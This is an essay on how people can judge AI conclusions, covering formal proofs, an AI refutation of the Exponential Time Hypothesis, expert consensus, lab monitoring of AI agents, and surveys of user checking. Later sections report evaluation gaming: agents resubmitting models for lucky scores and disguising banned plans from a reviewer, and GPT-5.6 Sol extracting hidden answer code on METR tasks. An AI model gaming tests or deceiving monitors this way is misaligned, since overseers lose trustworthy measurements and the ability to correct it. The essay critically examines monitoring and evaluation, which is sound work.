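Lean lets people check a proof with a test they trust, even if they don't trust its source. Collas (2026) argues that this makes mathematics uniquely well placed among the sciences to check AI companies' claims, because "a proof answers to no one's permission". Woit similarly compares mathematics with theoretical physics. He says that when a long AI-written paper includes a Lean proof of something new and important, readers know the paper contains something of value. They have no such assurance with a long paper proposing a new theory of quantum gravity, and language models are very good at producing text that only looks valuable.

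The method carries over most directly to software. A programmer can prove that the code in a hospital's drug pump will never set a rate above 10 millilitres an hour. The hospital could then accept that the code stays within this limit, even if it came from an AI that nobody trusts. A person would still have to decide whether 10 millilitres an hour is safe for a child, and an engineer would have to test whether the pump delivers the rate the code sets.

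Most conclusions people want from AI depend on facts of that second kind. No proof could show that a patient has gout, because the diagnosis depends on what is in his toe. Somebody could prove that an AI system has a precisely defined property, such as never sending a message without a person's approval. But nobody has a formal definition of "safe" that covers everything people worry about, so they would still argue about the definition after a proof, as Woit and the committee did about Yang–Mills.

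The difference between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code also matters where nobody can write a formal proof. A biopsy can confirm an AI's diagnosis of cancer without confirming the reasons the AI gave for it. A junior doctor who uses those reasons to learn how to read later scans needs separate evidence that the reasons are right.

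## AI conclusions against expert consensus

A patient who can't judge an AI's conclusion can at least ask whether doctors agree with it. If nearly all of them say the opposite, he has to weigh one unfamiliar source against a whole profession. How much the doctors' agreement should count depends on how they reached it.

### What agreement among experts is worth

In the 1970s most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Most had learned this from much the same textbooks, and few had looked for another cause. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium caused most ulcers. Thousands of doctors had held the earlier view, but their agreement added little to the evidence from the few studies it rested on.

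Mathematicians often come to believe a conjecture because nobody has refuted it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in combinatorial geometry, according to Fortune (2026). The mathematician Will Sawin told Gizmodo that Erdős was unsure of the conjecture at first, but seems to have grown a little more confident as nobody found a better construction. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard says that people's belief in the conjecture probably limited their progress. If she is right, the lack of a counterexample was weaker evidence than it seemed, because people who believe a conjecture have little reason to look for one.

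Suppose a conjecture is as likely to be true as false, and that a serious search has a 10% chance of finding a counterexample if one exists. After 20 failed searches, the probability that the conjecture is true is about 89%. After only two, it is 55%. Experts could feel equally sure in both cases, so it helps to know how many of them have tried to prove the consensus wrong.

### The false-alarm rate

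Suppose expert agreement makes a hypothesis 95% likely to be true, but an AI rejects it. The AI rejects 90% of false hypotheses and 5% of true ones. Out of 1,000 hypotheses with this much expert support, 950 are true and 50 are false. The AI rejects 45 of the false ones and about 47 of the true ones, so a hypothesis it rejects has about a 49% chance of being false.

If the AI wrongly rejected only 0.1% of true hypotheses, it would make about one such mistake in the 950, and its rejections would be right about 98% of the time. With f for this false-alarm rate, the probability that a rejected hypothesis is false is

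(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × f)

| False-alarm rate (f) | Experts' agreement worth 95% | Experts' agreement worth 99% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 49% | 15% |
| 1% | 83% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |

The AI's success at spotting false hypotheses matters much less. If it caught only 45% of them instead of 90%, the 98% in the table would fall to 96%. A user choosing between the AI and the experts therefore most needs to know f.

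Developers rarely publish an AI's false-alarm rate, which is the share of true hypotheses that it would reject. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of the AI's claims that turn out to be wrong. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October release of results on 372 mathematical problems. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which the paper calls normal for frontier mathematics. Three out of 372 is 0.8%, but that is the share of the AI's claims that have failed so far, not its false-alarm rate. In the example above, a false-alarm rate of 5% meant that about half of the AI's rejections were wrong.

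Calculating f from the release requires knowing how many of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI posed were true hypotheses, and how many of those the model claimed to disprove. Any undiscovered mistakes would raise f.

Asking for a formal proof sharply reduces f. Nearly all the remaining risk is that the formal statement means something different from what people think it means.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

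Imagine a long list of conditions, each about three on-off switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is on". The problem called 3-SAT is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings of n switches takes 2^n attempts, which doubles with each extra switch. Cleverer methods exist, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that they can only do so much. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that there is some constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least

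2^(c × n)

steps in the worst case. If c were 0.1, for instance, the work would still double with every ten extra switches.

Quanta Magazine reported in 2015 that most researchers in the field assumed a stronger hypothesis that implies the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told WIRED that about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

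A typical paper among those 800 proves that if ETH is true, some other problem is hard too. That proof holds whether or not ETH is true, so it isn't evidence for ETH. The papers did create more ways to refute ETH, since a fast enough algorithm for any of those other problems would have been enough. But few people spend years looking for an algorithm they think can't exist. Ryan Williams of MIT, a prominent doubter, told AFP that he had never fully believed ETH and now "felt vindicated" (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*).

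On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out factors that grow much more slowly, the new algorithm takes

2^(K × n × log log n / √log n)

steps, where K is some constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below c × n however small c is, and ETH fails.

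Alkan (2026), in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, cites estimates that the bound in OpenAI's Lean proof improves on trying every setting only for problems with more than about 10^2,389 switches, far more than anybody could store. Running the algorithm and timing it therefore cannot confirm the disproof, so only a proof can settle the dispute.

### What the machine checks cover

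OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly slower running time than its paper does, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. Either is fast enough to refute ETH, so the difference doesn't affect whether ETH is false. But anyone who wants to cite the faster time has to rely on the written proof.

Anthropic's Lean proof covers its paper's main theorem, but Anthropic says AI models wrote the proof, other copies of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the paper. Anthropic warns in the proof's notes that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". When it published the proof, Anthropic knew of no person who had made that comparison either.

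Volunteers have since done part of the work. Alkan reports that they reran both Lean proofs under independent checkers. According to Novaknown, a volunteer named Totó Busnello read both formal statements by hand but didn't compare them with the papers. Carlos Toledo noticed that both companies had measured running time on a simplified theoretical machine and had not formalized the step from there to an ordinary computer. In early November he reported Lean proofs that close this gap for both. Agents built on Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote the connecting proofs, and some of the steps are still in prose. Toledo adds that nobody has proved that the Lean files define ETH as textbooks do, so people still have to judge this by reading them. Anthropic kept its file short so that a person could check it.

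### Two disproofs or one

Agreement between AIs from two companies is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. In the example with a 5% false-alarm rate, an independent second AI that also rejected the hypothesis would raise the chance that the hypothesis was false from 49% to about 94%. If the second AI repeated half of the first one's false alarms, the chance would rise only to about 63%.

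The two ETH results are suspiciously similar. Novaknown reports that both models found their algorithms on 16 October, and the two papers claim the same running time. Similar training data could explain this, as could a recent human paper that brought the result within reach of both models. Any sensible approach to the problem may also lead to that running time.

Independence matters less than usual for the theorem itself, because a sound Lean proof is no weaker if two models found it in the same way. It matters more for whatever Lean doesn't check, such as the step about ordinary computers. Both companies left that step informal, so comparing their work would not have revealed that anything was missing.

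Simpler proofs provide better confirmation. Within two days of the announcements, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted follow-up proofs that aim for simplicity rather than the best running time, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another simpler refutation. The main ideas in these proofs may have come from the AI systems, but a specialist who can follow every step doesn't need to trust those systems or the Lean definitions.

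### A review by the people who were contradicted

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says that it asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. For ETH, OpenAI approached Williams, a well-known sceptic of the hypothesis, and he brought in Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed it, so the group's members don't all have a reason to hope for the same answer. They work unpaid and signed no confidentiality agreement.

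They began their examination by saying that their involvement "should not be taken as certification of the claim". Novaknown reports that by 28 November they had issued no verdict and set no date for one, though they had proposed an online meeting before the end of the year. Impagliazzo told *Science* that the result was "not 100% certain".

Other experts have not waited. Fortnow wrote on 28 October that it was "safe to assume" ETH was "toast", though he said he had not verified the proof. His conclusion seems reasonable given the Lean proofs. But if hundreds of his colleagues now say the same, they will mostly be relying on the same checks and on each other, much as doctors relied on their textbooks about ulcers.

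Waiting for reviewers doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct, either. László Babai's fast algorithm for comparing networks stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in the proof, which had no Lean version. Babai then repaired the error.

People also don't need certainty to act. A doctoral student about to spend three years on results that assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) should probably change topic now, since even a 50% chance that ETH is false makes the project too risky. Fortnow notes that the consequences derived from ETH could still be true, but researchers would need other reasons to believe them.

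### A scan the physician calls normal

A more ordinary version of this conflict arises when a physician reads a scan as normal and an AI flags it. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a "rule of disagreement". The physician goes ahead if the AI's reading matches hers. Otherwise, a second human gives an opinion, rather than the hospital following the AI or letting the physician overrule it. Kempt and Nagel want to use AI as much as possible while keeping people responsible for the diagnosis.

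Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have cancer. The physician misses 20 of the cancers and correctly calls 9,400 healthy scans normal. Of the scans she called normal, the AI flags 12 of the 20 with cancer and 470 (5%) of the healthy ones. Only 2.5% of these 482 flagged scans show cancer. Suppose a second physician would spot 8 of the 12 cancers and wrongly flag a tenth of the 470 healthy scans.

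| Rule | Extra patients recalled | Extra cancers found | Extra scans people must read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the AI | 482 | 12 | 0 |
| Let the physician overrule it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a second physician | 55 | 8 | 482 |

Following the AI finds the most cancers. It is worthwhile if finding a cancer does more than about 39 times as much good as a needless recall does harm. That may well be true when a recall means one more scan, but not when it means surgery. If the false-alarm rate were 0.5% instead of 5%, the required ratio would fall to about 4.

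Letting a physician overrule an AI's reading of scans wastes its advice in the cases where she missed something. She might look again and change her mind, but she has already judged the scans once and may make the same mistake again.

The second opinion works well here because the second physician notices most of what the first one missed. If the AI were detecting a pattern that no radiologist recognises, the second physician would probably agree with the first, since both had the same training. Kempt and Nagel's rule therefore helps least where the AI is better than every available human. It also doesn't catch the 8 cancers that both the physician and the AI missed, because nobody asks for a second opinion when the two agree. A busy physician could also avoid the delay of a second opinion by agreeing with the AI.

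A hospital can check whether the physicians were right to overrule the AI by following up some of the patients whom the AI flagged and both physicians cleared. If none of them develops cancer, the physicians were right.

### An alarm that doctors were right to doubt

Wong and colleagues (2021) did this kind of check in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a system from the company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the system raised an alarm in 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 cases of sepsis.

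About 12% of the hospital stays in which the system raised an alarm involved sepsis, so a doctor who examined a flagged patient and ruled out sepsis would usually have been right. The system identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics. An older system's failure is weak evidence about the accuracy of today's models, but the hospital discovered the failure only because it compared the alarms with what happened to the patients.

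### When experts supply the answer key

Developers often score a diagnostic system against experts' readings, because many patients never have a biopsy or other test that would settle the diagnosis. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf followed managers at a large American hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy, measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them. The labels recorded experts' conclusions, but the tools had learned none of the methods experts use to deal with uncertain cases.

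Scoring against expert labels made those tools look better than they were, but it can also make a good system look worse than it is. Suppose experts label 1,000 scans normal, but 20 of them show an early cancer. An AI flags 18 of those 20, along with 10 healthy scans. Measured against the experts' labels, it has raised 28 false alarms, a rate of 2.8%. Its real false alarm rate is 10 out of 980, or about 1%. An AI that copied the experts would get a perfect score while missing all 20 cancers.

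The measured false-alarm rate makes the experts seem more trustworthy than they are, because they graded the test. In the example where the experts' consensus had a 95% chance of being right, the measured rate of 2.8% gives the AI's objection a 63% chance of being right, while the true rate of 1% gives it 83%.

A hospital could ask a larger panel to reread the disputed scans without knowing which reading came from the AI. This removes careless mistakes and any prejudice for or against machines, but not a mistake that the whole profession makes. To catch that kind of mistake, the hospital needs biopsies or scans taken a few years later.

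### What could settle the dispute

People who can check an AI's answer directly hardly need to know how often it raises false alarms. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced that Claude Fable 5 had helped him refute the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of polynomial formula can always be reversed. Mathematicians can check a counterexample by calculating that the formula is of that kind and gives the same output for two different inputs. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians verified the result, and according to Fortune, others had verified it by the time Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London woke up the next morning.

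A literature search settled a dispute in October 2025, this time in the expert's favour. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. OpenAI's staff had misdescribed GPT-5's work, and anyone who believed them would have been as wrong as if its mathematics had been at fault.

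Outcomes can settle a dispute about a scan or a forecast, though sometimes too late to help the patient. Until then, a hospital can often choose the action that would do the least harm if it turned out to be wrong, such as repeating the scan in six months.

Ethical disputes have no agreed answer key for testing an AI's reliability. Suppose an AI concludes, against most medical ethicists, that doctors should sometimes lie to patients for their own good. Without an answer key, nobody can measure how often the AI rejects a correct consensus. The ethicists have no record of confirmed answers either, so there is no obvious basis for giving their consensus a 95% chance of being right, or any other probability.

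People can still examine an AI's argument against a consensus among ethicists. They can ask the AI which premise the ethicists would deny, and check whether someone has already rebutted it. They can also give the argument, in plain words and without saying where it came from, to ethicists who disagree with each other on the question. If several change their minds, the argument deserves more attention, though ethicists who trained together may share a blind spot. But if a hospital changed its policy on lying because an AI recommended it, no test could show a week later that the AI was wrong, as a biopsy can for a diagnosis.

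## AI developers' use of AI to assess AI

In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, too many for its staff to watch. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. That month it blocked roughly 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review, and people see about 50 of those.

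Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. It must therefore read 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people see about one in every one or two million.

Reviewing the 50 cases the system ranks as most urgent shows staff how many of its top alarms are false, but not what it missed. To estimate that, they would have to read a random sample of the transcripts it cleared. If they read 300 a week for a year and found nothing serious, the 3/n rule would put the rate of serious misses below about one in 5,000, which could still mean 10,000 misses a week.

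### Claude's share of the research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working without humans). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did not reach AL5 in any area.

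Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Kim, Goel and their colleagues found that AI judges tend to overrate models related to themselves, and here Claude was rating Claude's work. The judges in their study graded answers, though, so the results don't show how large any bias would be when a model divides credit for a piece of work.

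A constant bias would have raised February's figure too, so it can't easily explain a rise from 1% to 26%. A change in record-keeping might explain part of it, for example if staff began mentioning Claude in messages where they had previously left it out. Anthropic could test the ratings by having staff rate 200 randomly chosen tasks without seeing how Claude rated them. A sample of that size would be enough to estimate the share to within about six percentage points.

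### Ten failures with a score

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude can make other models safer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. These were:

- agreeing with a user's false beliefs
- answering harmful requests disguised by a trick (a jailbreak)
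- obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, write up a method, train a small model with it for about half an hour, and send the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents saw the scores but not the test questions.

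Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

(score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the results from each benchmark using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

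Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Its best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They mostly worked in conversations run by Petri, an automated tool designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic doesn't call this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The scoring rule probably made this handicap worse, since an idea that made no progress on just one benchmark scored zero overall. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the checks on general ability scored above zero.

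Claude's result was also the best of about 150 attempts, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. Anthropic's most striking comparison, in which Claude closed 85% of the deception gap and people closed 20%, also needs care because the human figure is an average over six researchers. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

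### Claude checking Claude

Claude did much of the checking in this study as well. Before each method ran, one copy of Opus 4.8 read its code to check that the method didn't use benchmark data or copy a stronger model's behaviour. Afterwards Opus 4.8 looked for cheating in all 1,601 attempts and confirmed 39 cases. In most of them, an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In eight, an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer, for example by disguising a banned plan. None of the 39 produced a method that the researchers reported.

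Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's written reasoning still tends to reveal its bad intentions. That justifies some confidence, but the 39 cases don't show how many others the monitor missed. The agent and the monitor were also the same model, so the monitor might find the same shortcuts acceptable as the agent did. Even if people read a random 60 of the remaining 1,562 attempts and found no cheating, there could still be about 78 more cases.

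In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a model that scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on Epoch's index of general ability. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full safety training. This is an impressive result for some 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, which is also the score Anthropic reports. In the main experiments, Petri was a fresh test because nobody had chosen methods by their Petri scores.

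Chen and colleagues say their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, or to failures that nobody has a benchmark for.

### The same model without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse at research that no program could score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Opus 4.8. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model is receiving tables of data unlike those it was trained on. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

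The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented the weak negative results as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

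A safety assessor could make the same mistake by trying a few tests for deception, finding nothing, and concluding that a model isn't deceptive. Nguyen noticed the mistake because he had spent months on the question. Bowkis and colleagues worry about cases where neither people nor AI agents would notice such a mistake.

The agents also had AI reviewers. In fifteen rounds, their own reviewing tool never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When one outside AI reviewer was much more lenient than the rest and recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its review too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues note that they can't tell how accurate the AI reviewers were. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as accurate. Including papers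 that experts had accepted would show whether the AI reviewers could distinguish them from papers that deserved rejection.

The study is small, and its human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, produced similar results on one of the two questions, but newer models may do better. Still, Opus 4.8 outscored 28 researchers on benchmarks but failed on both open questions, which is a reason to assign a low probability that success on benchmarks carries over to open questions.

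### One test with three results

Even an AI's record on questions with known answers can become impossible to interpret. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its standard set of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the set has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses them to estimate how long a task takes people when a model has a 50% chance of completing it.

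METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

| Cheating attempts counted as | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
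| Nothing (left out) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

For example, suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 80% if the tester counts it as success, and 60% if the tester leaves those five tasks out.

None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so the first figure may be too low. The last figure credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

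METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI provided. The conclusion is probably correct, but METR's own test was no longer the main evidence for it.

### A company's reports about itself

By Hume's standard for witnesses, a company's reports about itself are most believable when they embarrass it. After studying cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic's interest in the 26% figure is less clear. A high number helps market Claude, but it also supports the case for slowing AI development, which the company's chief executive was making that same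 month.

A company's records can establish that something happened. If Anthropic's logs show an agent disguising a banned plan, at least one agent did so. The logs are much weaker evidence that something didn't happen, because people see only the cases that the company's monitors select.

Even a fall in observed misbehaviour is hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models show much less misbehaviour, since they may have learned to avoid detection. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. METR says outsiders can't rule out hidden misbehaviour with the usual tests before release, because doing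 so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

### What outsiders can examine

Outsiders can sometimes judge a company's conclusion without repeating its experiments. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's case included a survey on the use of its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Readers can find gaps like these in a written argument, but they can't tell from it whether the data are correct.

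Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own employees. These evaluators could test the company's conclusions by reading the transcripts behind a summary, sampling transcripts that the monitors cleared, or repeating an experiment. If they only confirmed that the required reviews had taken place, they would be checking the company's procedure rather than its conclusions.

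It also matters whether evaluators may publish what they find. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing any that depended on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

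OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how teams of the company's strongest models try to escape from the isolated systems in which it trains AI. Outsiders can also try to prove a company wrong. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in October 2026. Such weaknesses are easy to confirm, and finding one proves much more than a search that finds none.

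### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue training a frontier model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

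Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how the process would work. Once the case is complete, someone outside the group that wrote it looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training. Auditors get enough access to verify its claims. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a priority alarm.

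The dissenting report and the audit can test the conclusion itself if the people who produce them understand the evidence. The veto and the automatic stop work only if a person or a monitor has noticed a problem. A good safety case would help by stating its assumptions. If one assumption were that a monitor catches 99% of sabotage attempts, an auditor could ask who tested the monitor and on what. If another AI had graded the test, the auditor would have to ask the same question about that AI.

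The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. OpenAI names its own advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as possible reviewers, so neither is independent of OpenAI.

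OpenAI later proposed that AI companies agree on common limits, and that each show its safeguards are adequate before exceeding one. The first check would be how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, the proposal doesn't specify the first limit or what a company would have to show to pass.

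## Surveys, field data and legal rules

AI companies can pay for monitors and auditors, but most people who use AI at work or at home decide for themselves whether to check an answer. Researchers have studied how often people check answers by surveying them and by analysing their conversations with chatbots.

### What people say they do

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The full report, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), found that 66% of employees who use AI have relied on its output at work without evaluating it. When asked how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information", 34% said never, 24% rarely, and 42% sometimes or more often. The 66% therefore includes people who skipped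 the check once or twice. The 42% is a better estimate of how many do it with any regularity, though it may be too low because people don't like to admit carelessness.

Later surveys asked different groups different questions:

| Who answered | What they said |
| --- | --- |
| 2,000 British workers, October 2026 | 24% verify AI answers before proceeding |
| Over 1,100 professional developers, 2026 | 48% always verify AI code before committing it |
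| 1,000 British university students, May 2026 | 15% always check AI output, 28% usually do, 19% rarely or never do |

*This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* (Cawley, 2026) reports the figure for workers, which comes from a survey for the training company O'Reilly. Of those workers, 39% had acted on wrong or unsuitable answers. Sonar surveyed the developers, 96% of whom said they don't fully trust AI-generated code. O'Reilly sells training and Sonar sells tools for checking code, so both companies benefit if readers conclude that people check too little. The student figures, from King's College London, appear in Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026). Among students who use AI, 85% had found problems with its work, which means few of them can have skipped checking because they thought it never made mistakes.

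Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 1,106 employed American adults about how much they edited what AI produced. They used 66% of outputs with at most minor edits, but only 6% with no changes. These figures don't measure how much they checked, because a worker may read a report closely and find nothing to fix, or rewrite its opening without checking any of its numbers.

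### What their conversations show

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026 for signs of checking by users. Users checked facts in 8.7% of the conversations, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8%, and pointed out that Claude might lack some context in 20.3%. They checked facts in 5.5% of conversations where Claude produced something like a document or a program, compared with 9.2% of the others. People may check work less carefully when it seems finished, but they may also test a program by running it, which the conversation wouldn't show.

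Observed checking is much rarer than the surveys suggest, but the figures measure different things. Suppose a user has 20 conversations a week, eight of which contain a fact that matters to her, and she looks up four of those facts on Google. She can truthfully say she checks half the time when it matters, but her conversations show no checking. The survey respondents and the Claude users are also different people. To measure the gap properly, researchers could ask users about their habits and then, with permission, record everything those same users do with an AI's answers for a week.

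Checking AI output outside the conversation seems common among keen users. For Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, an AI interviewer questioned 129 people who had signed up for a course on using AI. About half described checking Claude's output against something external, such as a document, a test or another person. Ten described asking a second AI, which may share the first one's mistakes. The barrier to checking that people named most often was lack of expertise, not lack of time as Anthropic had expected. One person watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice about plants. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, reviewers had the expertise but not enough time.

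### Conversations in which users hand over their judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for a more serious kind of reliance, in which a conversation could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their values. In one common pattern, users asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, apparently sent its words unchanged, and came back for the next message.

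Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary, the potential for seriously distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were most common where an independent check is often hardest to find. They made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software.

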